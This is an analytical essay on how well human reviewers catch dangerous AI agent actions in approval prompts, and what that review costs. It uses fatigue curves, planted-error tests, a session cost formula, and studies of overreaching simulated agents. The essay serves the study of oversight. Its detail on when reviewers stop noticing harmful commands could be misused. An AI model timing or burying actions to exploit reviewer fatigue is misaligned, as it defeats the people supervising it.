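Comparing busy reviewers with less busy ones is a poor way to measure the effect of load. In the 2023 airport study, the researchers randomly assigned screeners to short or long sessions but didn't assign the load, which they measured as the number of images a screener had analysed per minute since the session began. Screeners who hurried therefore had a higher measured load, so haste may have caused some of the extra misses at high load.

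The same problem affects an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise. When screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate for planted threats fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. When they analysed fewer, it held steady.

A company can avoid this by having a computer decide each morning whether a developer gets 40 prompts or 200, with colleagues handling the rest. Both loads should be spread over the same working hours, so that the developer doesn't work longer on heavy days, and should contain the same share of planted errors. If that share is 1%, a developer sees an average of two planted errors on a heavy day and 0.4 on a light one. Collecting 106 planted errors at each load takes 53 heavy developer-days and 265 light ones, or about 16 working days for a team of 20.

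Most of the expense therefore comes from measuring reviewers on days when they have little to review. A team could save time by planting a larger share of errors on those days, but then both the error rate and the workload would differ between light and heavy days, making it hard to tell which one changed how many errors reviewers caught.

### Checking a sample of real decisions

A second reviewer can also recheck a random sample of real decisions. This avoids the artificial look of planted errors and doesn't change the base rate, but it finds very few misses. If one action in 1,000 is bad and reviewers catch 60%, a sample of 5,000 approved actions will contain about two bad ones. At five minutes each, checking the sample would take more than 400 hours.

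The team can save most of that time by using an automated detector to choose what to check. A detector that flags 95% of bad actions and 5% of good ones would flag about 250 of the 5,000 approved actions, probably including both bad ones. The team should still check a small random sample of the rest to learn what kinds of bad action the detector misses. Rechecking blocked actions shows how often reviewers stop good work, and it takes less time because there are fewer blocked actions than approved ones.

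Second reviewers also miss bad actions. If two reviewers check the same actions independently, a standard way to estimate the total number of bad ones is to multiply the number each found, then divide by the number both found. Anthropic's data allow a rare test of this formula, because all 1,053 commands were known to be dangerous. Testers blocked 143, the classifier blocked 937, and both blocked 137. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that 35 dangerous commands got past both, but 110 actually did.

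The estimate is too low because the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. However, the same data give a good estimate of the testers' catch rate. They blocked 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, or 14.6%, compared with a true rate of 13.6%. A second reviewer who catches most bad actions can therefore be used to estimate a weaker first reviewer's catch rate, but the overlap between the two gives a poor estimate of how many bad actions both miss.

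### Telling reviewers about the test

Reviewers should know that planted errors will appear, but not when or in what form. In the 2023 airport study, every screener gave informed consent. The aviation authorities allowed the longer sessions only on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped if security suffered. A company that gives some developers more to review to see whether they miss more needs a similar rule for stopping.

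Announcing the tests may make developers more careful, at least for a while, so the first weeks of results deserve less weight. Keeping the tests secret would avoid this, but developers who discover one may stop trusting the prompts, or assume that any alarming command is another test and approve it.

Reviewers should also know who will see their results and how those results will be used. According to GAO, American screeners who miss too many planted images in a month must take remedial training. Penalties like this give people a reason to learn what planted errors look like and to warn their colleagues. Judging one person reliably takes hundreds of planted errors, so a company that wants to put a price on review gains little from individual scores and can promise to use only the team's results.

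### Signs of a bad measurement

Several patterns in the results should make a team doubt its catch rate:

- Reviewers catch more than 90% of planted errors. Most of the errors are probably too easy, and a real decline will be hard to detect.
- Reviewers block the harmless twins nearly as often as the planted errors. They may be reacting to something odd about the test prompts rather than to the danger.
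- The catch rate for a particular planted error rises each time the team reuses it, while the rate for new ones stays the same. People have learned to recognise it.
- A second review finds that reviewers approved real actions of a kind they nearly always block when planted.
- Results are missing for some teams or busy periods. GAO found that some American airports had failed to send their planted-image results to the national database in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. If the busiest sites are the ones that don't report, the average will look too good.
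- Somebody reclassified a planted error as harmless after seeing how many people approved it. The action may really have been harmless, but the decision should come from people who haven't seen the results.

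## Turning a falling catch rate into a price

Once a team knows its catch rate at different points in a session, it can price the bad actions that get through, which can easily cost more than the reviewers' wages. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated mixed teams of developers and AI agents under 432 sets of assumptions about skill, speed and prices. In the cheapest teams, bugs that reached users were the largest cost, ahead of salaries and the agents' fees, and 61% of the money spent on agents went on finding bugs. Pricing human review requires two ideas from the simulation: automated code reviewers become less effective as they get more code to review, and supervising agents uses up hours from the developers' fixed budget.

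### The cost of a session

The expected cost of a session in which one person answers n approval prompts is

C = nc + bL × Σ(1 − hᵢ) + (1 − b)K × Σfᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over all the prompts, from the first to the nth, and

- c is the cost of the reviewer's time for one prompt, including the time it takes to get back to other work;
- b is the base rate of bad actions;
- L is the average loss when a bad action goes through;
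- hᵢ is the catch rate at the ith prompt;
- fᵢ is the false-block rate at the ith prompt;
- K is the cost of wrongly blocking one good action.

A budget that counts review minutes includes only the first term. The second term is the chance that an action is bad and the reviewer misses it, b(1 − hᵢ), multiplied by L to convert it into money. The third term is the equivalent cost for good actions that the reviewer stops.

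If nobody reviewed anything, the expected loss would be nbL. Reviewing the ith prompt is therefore worthwhile if

bLhᵢ > c + (1 − b)Kfᵢ.

This is the rule for answering hospital alarms, extended to cover two kinds of reviewer error. A reviewer can read a prompt and still miss the danger, whereas a nurse who goes to the bedside will usually see whether the patient is in trouble. A reviewer can also do damage by blocking good work.

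L is the hardest of these to estimate. It should cover repairs and lost work as well as direct damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the cost of each task an agent completes should include failed attempts, recovery and review.

Later checks reduce L. If automated tests stop 60% of the bad actions that reviewers miss, a $5,000 loss becomes $2,000 on average. Wang and colleagues point out that a second check's value depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches, and that two checks that read the same information tend to miss the same things. The tests may therefore stop a much smaller share of the reviewers' misses than of bad actions in general.

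The formula also assumes that reviewers catch expensive and cheap bad actions equally often. Suppose half of all bad actions cost $1,000 and half cost $9,000, for an average of $5,000. A reviewer who catches 10% of the cheap ones and 24% of the expensive ones has a catch rate of 17%, but prevents 22.6% of the losses. If the two rates are swapped, the catch rate is still 17%, but the reviewer prevents only 11.4% of the losses. A team with enough data should calculate the second term separately for each kind of bad action and add the results.

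False blocks often do little harm, since the agent can try another way or the developer can change their mind. The number of false blocks may also change over a session. In most of the medical studies, readers flagged fewer healthy cases as they went on, which lowers the third term, but the number can also rise. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists in which readers correctly cleared 83% of normal cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

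### A worked example

The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real team. Each prompt takes 30 seconds of a developer's time, which costs $0.75 at $90 an hour. One action in 1,000 is bad, and each bad action that goes through costs $5,000, so the expected loss from an unreviewed action is $5. The catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the 61st. Anthropic measured those two rates early in a session and after 50 or more prompts, but the straight line between them is an assumption. The example ignores the cost of false blocks for now.

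| Prompt | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of time | Net gain | Cost per bad action caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 17% | $0.85 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $4,400 |
| 11th | 15% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 31st | 11% | $0.55 | $0.75 | −$0.20 | $6,800 |
| 61st | 5% | $0.25 | $0.75 | −$0.50 | $15,000 |

The last column is the cost of the time spent on each prompt divided by the chance of catching a bad action. At the first prompt, that chance is 0.001 × 0.17, or about one in 5,900, so at $0.75 per prompt, one catch costs about $4,400. At the 61st prompt, one catch takes 20,000 prompts. The developer spends the same 30 seconds on every prompt, so a budget measured in minutes would not show that a catch has become more than three times as expensive.

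Review stops saving money after about the 11th prompt, where catching a bad action costs as much as letting it through. From then on, if the company can only review the actions or let them run unreviewed, letting them run costs less.

Reviewing all 61 prompts costs $45.75 in time and prevents $33.55 of expected losses, so the company is $12.20 worse off than with no review. Reviewing the first ten prompts gains $0.55 in total, the 11th breaks even, and the 12th through 21st lose enough to cancel the gain. A manager who checks only whether the total is still positive would therefore stop about ten prompts too late.

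Hardly anyone would notice this from day to day, because a session of 61 prompts has only a 6% chance of containing a bad action. Over 250 sessions, the agent proposes about 15 bad actions and the developer stops fewer than two of them. The developer's review time costs about $11,400 and prevents about $8,400 in losses, while the missed actions cost about $68,000.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If the catch rate started at 15% instead of 17%, the first prompt would only break even. If each prompt took eight seconds, as in Yan's experiment, it would cost $0.20 and all 61 would be worth reviewing. If the developer sped up during the session, from 30 seconds to about nine, a catch would cost $4,400 throughout, because the time saved would offset the fall in the catch rate. More bad actions would still get through.

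False blocks matter here because the margin is thin. If the developer wrongly blocks 3% of good actions and each false block costs $2, that adds $0.06 to the cost of reviewing each prompt, and review no longer saves money after about the fifth prompt. If each false block costs more than about $3.33, even the first prompt isn't worth reviewing.

### Changing the loss or the base rate

For a given catch rate, the value of a review depends only on the base rate multiplied by the loss, which is the expected loss per unreviewed action. Dividing the $0.75 cost of a review by that expected loss gives the lowest catch rate at which review pays for itself.

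| Bad actions | Loss from each | Expected loss per action | Break-even catch rate | Prompts worth reviewing | Result of reviewing all 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | Over 100% | None | −$42.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | 75% | None | −$39.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 | 15% | First 11 | −$12.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 | 15% | First 11 | −$12.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | 7.5% | First 48 | +$21.35 |
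| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $50 | 1.5% | All | +$289.75 |

The catch rate alone doesn't determine whether review is worthwhile. In the first row, even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth the time. In the last, a reviewer who catches only one bad action in 20 still saves several times what they cost.

For simplicity, the table uses the same catch rates in every row, which is probably wrong. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the catch rates are likely too high in the 1-in-10,000 rows and too low in the 1-in-100 row.

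Few teams know their base rate well. Suppose someone carefully rechecks 5,000 actions and finds five bad ones. That suggests a rate of one in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 3,100 to one in 430. If a bad action costs $5,000, review is never worth its cost at the lowest rate in that range, but it is worth it for the first 53 prompts at the highest.

A team that can't estimate harm in dollars can use relative penalties instead. Turan assigns 50 points for letting a forbidden action run, five for letting through an action that needed approval, and one for sending a safe action to a person. With these penalties, sending almost every action to a person gave the lowest total penalty on the test set.

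Of the 125 test actions, 83 were forbidden or needed approval. Letting everything run would bring an average penalty of about 14.5 points per action, compared with 0.6 for sending everything to a reviewer who is never wrong. If only one action in 1,000 were forbidden and the rest were safe, the penalty would be 0.05 points per action for letting everything run and one point for sending everything to a person. Whether a 50-to-1 ratio between the penalties for running a forbidden action and sending an action to a person justifies universal review therefore depends on how common dangerous actions are.

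### The cost of a needless prompt

Suppose the agent asks permission to list the files in a folder, which can't do any harm. Answering the prompt takes $0.75 of the developer's time and prevents nothing. If the catch rate falls with each prompt answered, it also makes the developer slightly less likely to catch a harmful action in later prompts.

To calculate that second cost, put the needless prompt ahead of 60 real ones. The real prompts, which would have been numbers 1 to 60, become numbers 2 to 61. The sum of their catch rates falls by

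(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₆₀) − (h₂ + h₃ + … + h₆₁) = h₁ − h₆₁.

All the terms between the first and last cancel. The needless prompt therefore costs bL(h₁ − h₆₁), which is the expected loss per action times the total fall in the catch rate. In the illustration, that is $5 × (17% − 5%), or $0.60, in addition to the $0.75 of time. A budget based only on time would omit 44% of the cost.

This holds for a curve of any shape because only its two endpoints matter. The loss from a needless prompt also depends on when it appears. In the middle of the session, with 30 real prompts still to come, the same prompt costs $0.30 in lost accuracy, while at the very end it takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

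The first few needless prompts do the most harm. If the catch rate stays at 5% from the 61st prompt on, putting 60 needless prompts ahead of the 60 real ones costs $18.30 in lost accuracy, or about $0.31 per needless prompt. The developer then catches 5% of bad actions on every real prompt, so adding more needless prompts doesn't lower accuracy any further.

When more is at stake, lost accuracy can cost much more than the reviewer's time. If one action in 100 is bad and each miss costs $5,000, the same needless prompt costs $6 in extra misses, eight times the cost of the time spent on it. Review is clearly worthwhile at those stakes, so the company loses a lot of money when reviewers become less accurate.

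The formula assumes that a needless prompt is as tiring as a real one. A request to list files probably takes less thought, which would make the $0.60 too high. The formula also ignores the low-prevalence effect, which would make the figure too low, because every harmless prompt makes bad actions rarer and so easier to miss.

### How much the shape of the curve matters

A straight line is the simplest assumption, and researchers have used others. Turan's reviewer works at full accuracy up to a set capacity and then gets steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues assume that people improve at first as they settle into the task, then decline along an S-shaped curve that starts gently, steepens and levels off. If x is the number of items a person has already judged, their accuracy is

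w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(x / x_peak)² up to the peak, and

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(x − x_mid))) after it.

Here w₀, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest levels of accuracy. The peak comes after x_peak items, the S-curve is halfway down after x_mid items, and k controls how steeply it falls. In one of the paper's tests, on images of colon tissue, the simulated experts start at 80% to 90% accuracy, peak at 90% to 100%, and end at 60% to 70%.

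The two parts of the formula don't quite meet at the peak. For a session of 100 items, Zhang and colleagues allow a peak at the tenth item, a midpoint at the 25th and a k of 0.05. If peak accuracy is 95% and base accuracy is 65%, those settings make accuracy drop by nearly ten percentage points as soon as the reviewer passes the peak. Anyone who uses the formula for pricing should plot the curve first.

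The next table applies these shapes to the illustration. The capacity curve stays at 17% for 25 prompts and then falls in a straight line to 5% at the 61st. The warm-up curve starts at 14%, reaches 17% after five prompts, is halfway down after 30 and approaches 5%, with k set to 0.2. The last two columns show the loss from a needless prompt, counting accuracy alone, when 60 or 30 real prompts are still to come.

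| Curve | Average catch rate | Prompts worth reviewing | Result of reviewing all 61 | Needless prompt, 60 to come | Needless prompt, 30 to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 17% | 17% | All | +$6.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Constant at 11% | 11% | None | −$12.20 | $0 | $0 |
| Straight line | 11% | 1st to 11th | −$12.20 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Capacity, then decline | 13.4% | 1st to 31st | −$5.00 | $0.60 | $0.50 |
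| Warm-up, then S-curve | 10.8% | 4th to 22nd | −$12.75 | $0.45 | $0.30 |

The result of a whole session depends only on the average catch rate, so the straight-line decline and the constant 11% give the same figure. A team that only wants to know what its current reviewing costs doesn't need to know the shape of the curve.

Deciding how many prompts to show requires knowing the shape of the curve. On the capacity curve, a needless prompt doesn't reduce accuracy during a short session, since 20 real prompts and one needless one are still within the capacity of 25. On the straight line, it costs $0.20. On the warm-up curve, a needless prompt before five real ones slightly improves detection, because the developer does some of the warming up on a prompt that doesn't matter.

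The shape of the curve doesn't affect the choice between review and no review when the whole curve lies on one side of the break-even rate. With one bad action in 100 and a $5,000 loss, the break-even catch rate is 1.5%, and every curve in the table stays far above it. Mou and colleagues reach the same conclusion about systems that send each case to either an AI model or a person. Tracking the person's fatigue improves the choice of where to send cases only if the person is more accurate than the model at some times and less accurate at others.

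Two measured points, such as 17% early and 5% late, aren't enough to distinguish these curves. An average can also decline smoothly even if no individual does. Mou and colleagues looked at 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small pictures. Only 18 of them lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half and the second, and their individual curves differed widely. One person was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then became far less accurate. Another dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered completely, while a third improved, held steady, declined and partly recovered. Picture labelling is easier than judging shell commands, but these differences are a reason not to apply one average curve to everyone.

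Suppose every developer's catch rate drops suddenly from 17% to 5%, and the drop is equally likely to come after any of the first 60 prompts. The team's average then falls in the same straight line as in the illustration. A needless prompt still costs $0.60, because it pushes one real prompt past each developer's drop. But the company would do better to find out when each developer's rate drops than to stop everyone after the 11th prompt, because each prompt gains it $0.10 before the drop and loses it $0.50 afterward.

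### What overnight recovery changes

All these calculations treat the session as a fresh start. Zhang and colleagues do the same, with workload returning to zero between sessions to represent a night's rest and no recovery within a session. If that is right, a needless prompt on Monday affects only Monday's later prompts, and spreading the work over more days improves detection at no extra cost in time. In the illustration, 60 prompts cost $45 of time however the company schedules them:

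| Schedule | Expected loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in one day | $33.30 | −$11.70 |
| 30 a day for two days | $42.30 | −$2.70 |
| 10 a day for six days | $48.30 | +$3.30 |

Partial recovery gives a much worse result. Suppose a night's rest removes only half the accumulated workload, and the developer answers 60 prompts every day. They start Tuesday as if they had already answered 30, with a catch rate of 11%. They start Wednesday at 8% and Friday at about 6%, close to where they ended on Monday. A test on Monday would then badly overstate the team's usual catch rate. Monday's needless prompts would also cost more than $0.60 each, because they would lower Tuesday's catch rate too.

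The best recent evidence on this comes from trainee radiologists. Mou and colleagues base one of their simulations on a study of 117,402 reports, which compared each trainee's draft with the version a senior colleague approved. The similarity between the two fell over the working day, rose again around midday, and recovered less towards the end of the week. That fits incomplete recovery, but a senior colleague may rewrite a report for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. Mou and colleagues also enlarged the swings considerably to give their system a harder test, and say that the resulting curves don't estimate real radiologists' performance, so the curves shouldn't be used to set a price.

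Reviewers can also recover within a session, as Mackworth's participants did when they took a half-hour break. A developer who answers 60 prompts over eight hours, with other work in between, may never get as tired as one who answers them in a single hour. A curve based only on the number of prompts would overstate the first developer's decline.

### When more review lets more danger through

The worked example shows that extra review can cost more than it saves. Turan's simulation suggests that extra review can also increase the number of dangerous actions that get through, which would make it harmful even if the reviewer's time were free.

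A program scores each of the 125 test actions for risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous ones bypass review, but the reviewer then exceeds their capacity and misses more. Turan tried a range of thresholds for reviewers with three different capacities:

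| Reviewer's capacity | Share sent to the reviewer for the best result | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 items | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 items | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending about 80 actions to review let through 42% of the dangerous ones, and sending all 125 let through 57%.

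Turan says that a best share below 100% follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The levels deserve even less weight than this pattern, because the simulation counts two-thirds of the actions as dangerous. These include 52 that only needed approval, such as discarding work the developer hasn't yet saved to the shared repository. Letting one of them through counts the same as letting through a forbidden action.

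Fatigue alone isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose all actions are equally risky and the catch rate depends only on how many prompts the reviewer has already answered. With n prompts, the expected number of catches is b(h₁ + … + hₙ). One more prompt adds bhₙ₊₁, which can't be negative, so the expected total never falls, however steeply the catch rate declines. Extra prompts therefore don't reduce safety, though they may cost far more than the added catches are worth.

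For catches to fall, the extra prompt has to take attention away from riskier ones. Put an action with a risk of b₀ ahead of m actions that each have a risk of b. The reviewer catches b₀h₁ more from the extra action and b(h₁ − hₘ₊₁) less from those behind it. The total falls only if

b₀ / b < 1 − hₘ₊₁ / h₁.

When 60 actions follow the extra prompt and the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the right-hand side is about 71%. An extra prompt at the start therefore reduces total catches if its risk is less than 71% of the average risk of the actions that follow. An extra prompt at the end can only add catches, because no actions follow it.

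Turan's simulation meets this condition because the scoring program has some ability to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, so the actions added by a lower threshold are mostly safer than those already under review. The reviewer also sees them mixed together instead of in order of risk. If the scores were random, all the actions would be equally risky on average, and reviewing everything would stop the most danger. If the reviewer took the highest scores first, the extra actions would come last and couldn't reduce the total danger stopped.

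A developer usually can't sort approval prompts this way, because the agent waits for an answer before it proposes the next action, but someone reviewing a batch of finished changes can. Turan's result is therefore more relevant to live approval than to reviewing a queue.

Catches can fall in one case even when all actions are equally risky. The formula assumes that a longer session doesn't change how carefully someone answers the early prompts, but a developer who expects many prompts may decide from the start to click through them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and the developer catches 17% of bad actions on a day with 60 prompts but 5% throughout a day with 200. They will stop 10.2 bad actions over 1,000 of the shorter days and 10 over 1,000 of the longer ones, despite reviewing more than three times as many prompts. Measuring this effect requires randomly assigning light and heavy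 days, because data from long sessions alone would show only a constant 5% catch rate.

### Common mistakes in pricing

The most expensive mistake is to assume the reviewer is perfect. In the worked example, each prompt costs $0.75 in review time. A perfect reviewer would save $5 per prompt, for a net gain of $259 over the session, while the actual reviewer loses the company $12.

A much smaller error in the assumed success rate of human review can also change the answer. *READY or Not* (2026) tests whether companies can rely on AI agents that hand some of their cases to people, and it assumes a success rate for the human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that let the agent handle some cases could exceed 77.5% reliability, and 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person.

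An agent's accuracy doesn't tell you how many reviews it needs, either. Wang and colleagues point to two agents in the same work whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required a person to review 39.2% of one agent's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 cases at $0.75 per review, that difference would cost $720 in reviewers' time, not counting the cost of any errors they missed.

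Some formulas use accuracy only to work out the cost of checking and leave out the cost of missed errors. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a cheap automated screener that decides which work a more expensive language model should review. If π is the share of work with errors, r is the share of that work the screener flags, and f is the share of good work it flags, then the screener sends πr + (1 − π)f of all work to full review. Screening saves money when it costs less than the full reviews it avoids. By this measure, a screener that flags nothing saves the most because it avoids every full review, even though it misses every error. *Jev-LiteMAS* states that the screener's error rates need separate assessment.

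Another mistake is to price the decline but not the low starting point. Missed actions in the 61-prompt session cost $271.45. If the catch rate had stayed at 17%, they would still have cost $253.15, so the decline accounts for only $18.30, or about 7% of the total. Someone who models fatigue carefully but assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, as Turan does, would count only the $18.30.

A correlation is also easy to mistake for the effect of load. Suppose a team splits like the testers in the earlier example, into careful developers who always catch 20% of bad actions and quick clickers who always catch 5%. The team's catch rate would appear to fall over a session even though nobody got worse.

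The session formula still gives the right price for what these developers now do, as long as it uses the catch rates of the people who answer each prompt. But removing a needless prompt would save only its $0.75 of time, and wouldn't save another $0.60 by improving accuracy. Limiting everyone to 11 prompts would also be wrong, because each prompt a careful developer reviews prevents $1.00 of expected loss for $0.75 of time, however late it comes. Each prompt a quick clicker reviews prevents only $0.25, so the company should give the prompts to the careful developers.

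## Comparing remedies by what they save

A remedy is worth what it takes off the cost of a session, less what it costs to run. Most remedies lower one part of that cost and can raise another:

| Remedy | What it should lower | What it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better alerts | Review time, and misses on the prompts that remain | Misses among actions that no longer cause a prompt |
| Standing rules | Review time | Misses, if the rules let bad actions run or people approve more of what is left |
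| Breaks, rotation and caps | Misses late in a session | Wages, or the number of actions nobody reviews |
| Friction | Misses | Review time on every prompt that has it |
| Automated first review | Review time and misses | False blocks |

Trials usually count how many alarms or prompts a remedy removed. This shows how much time people saved, but not whether they then caught more of the items that mattered.

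### Fewer, better alerts

Hospitals can cut alarms by adjusting their monitors. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that in one American study, a 15% adjustment to the heart-rate and breathing limits reduced non-actionable alarms by 43%. It also says the change did not compromise patient safety, but this is limited reassurance because a unit would need hundreds of real emergencies to detect a modest rise in misses.

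Training nurses seems to help too. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports 694 alarms before a set of workshops and 522 afterwards, while the share of true alarms rose from 20.3% to 50.2%. False alarms fell from about 552 to 255, but true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Better settings can remove false alarms, but they shouldn't nearly double the true ones. Perhaps the patients were sicker in the second period, or the observers classified alarms differently. If true alarms had stayed at 141, their share would have risen to only about 36%.

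Other projects had less success or different goals. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested software that helps nurses tailor alarms to each patient. Their goals were fewer alarms and a better experience for nurses, not a higher catch rate.

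Drug alerts can be studied more closely because the software records each response. Simpao, Ahumada and Desai (2015, *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules*) worked with a children's hospital that switched off irrelevant interaction alerts in three steps. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

The override rate can fall that much without pharmacists catching any more errors. Out of every 100 alerts, they originally accepted seven. If the hospital removed 50 alerts that they had always overridden, they would still accept seven, now out of 50, and the override rate would be exactly 86%. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut interruptive interaction alerts by 40%, but that figure also measures only the number of alerts.

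In January 2014, a hospital in Baltimore made a blunter change: it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after, and reports the counts behind its percentages. The table covers only orders that set off a single alert, so that each response can be matched to one kind of alert.

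| Kind of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, while the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. If the hospital also had about 4,461 severe alerts in the first period, and prescribers already accepted 3.9% of them, they would have accepted 223 of the other 14,756 alerts, or 1.5%. Removing those less severe alerts would then explain the whole rise in the acceptance rate. The study could not separate the two severities before the change, and it acknowledges that severe alerts alone might have shown no difference.

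The other rows are a better test of whether showing fewer alerts restores attention, because the hospital did not change the alerts in those rows. Prescribers accepted the same share of duplicate-drug warnings as before and a smaller share of allergy warnings. The comparison is imperfect because some of these orders used to set off an interaction alert too, which excluded them from the earlier count. Prescribers also still saw alerts on 16% of orders, down from 25.6%, which may have been too many for them to notice the difference.

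On these assumptions, the hospital gave up one accepted alert for every 66 it removed. At ten seconds an alert, removing 66 saves a prescriber 11 minutes. The change was a good one if those 11 minutes of work are worth more than the harm an accepted intermediate alert prevented, even if the change didn't improve anyone's attention.

Repeated alerts are safer to cut. Clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study overrode nearly every repeat of a drug alert they had already overridden, but accepted 42% of repeats when they had accepted the first alert. Software could therefore drop repeats after an override and keep the others.

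A team can do the same with approval prompts if the command and its target are identical. Similarity isn't enough, because a command that deletes one branch of a repository looks much like a command that deletes another.

If a prompt costs $0.75, a bad action loses $5,000 and reviewers catch 17% of bad actions, then by the break-even rule from the cost formula, a team should stop asking about any type of action that goes wrong less than about once in 1,100 times. If shorter sessions also keep reviewers more alert, the team can cut somewhat more prompts.

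### Standing rules

A person can decide in advance what an agent may do instead of answering each prompt. Yan compared this with two alternatives in the 113-person experiment cited earlier for its per-action group. All participants supervised the same simulated day, which involved sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model decided beforehand which of the 18 actions needed human review. It let eight run and referred ten, including all seven that overreached. The remaining participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside those categories and ran automatically.

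| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Catch rate | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added late recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Among the 94 people from the original assignment, the gap between the rules and per-action approval groups was 25 points.

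Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Together the 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The rules therefore did little harm, and the entire shortfall came from these participants approving prompts more often. If they had approved prompts at the same 40.3% rate as the people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 150 of the 245, a catch rate of 61%.

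Part of the difference in approvals could be selection, because people who wrote "never" for a category weren't counted in it, and they may have been the strictest. But selection can't explain the overall catch rate, which includes everyone. Yan's data don't show why the group approved more. After writing rules, people may have felt that the dangerous cases were already handled. Or the overreaching actions may have stood out less because there were fewer routine ones to approve.

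Either way, the result counts against the idea that fewer prompts make reviewers more accurate. Bad actions made up a larger share of the prompts in both groups that saw fewer prompts. That should have weakened the low-prevalence effect and raised their catch rates, but neither group did better. However, a session of 18 prompts is too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show whether rules would help someone who otherwise faces 200 a day.

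The rules also saved little time. People with rules spent about 13 seconds less than people who approved everything, with an interval from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. At $90 an hour, that saving is worth about $0.32. Each person with rules let through about 1.4 more overreaching actions, so the rules were worth using only if each extra miss cost less than about $0.23. The time saved would grow over many days, since people write the rules once, but so would the number of extra misses.

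Firmer rules would have caught more overreach. Both actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. If everyone had, the group's catch rate would have been 54% instead of 40%. Participants were reluctant to commit to firm rules even when they had a clear view. Before the task, Yan asked them what the assistant should do in cases like these. Their rules later sent 56 actions back to them that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24.

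People in all three groups felt equally in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

Real systems add another source of error because software has to work out which rule applies. Yan used fixed categories in the experiment but separately tested a model that sorts tools by their descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so these error rates are probably higher than a typical user would see.

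Software could also learn the rules from a person's past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy, rising to 94.4% where the model was most confident. But accuracy here means agreement with the user, so a model trained on someone who approves everything would score close to 100% without catching any request that should be refused.

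### Breaks, rotation and caps

Evidence on rest is mixed. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, but baggage screeners who stopped after 20 minutes did no better than colleagues who worked for up to an hour and paused when they liked.

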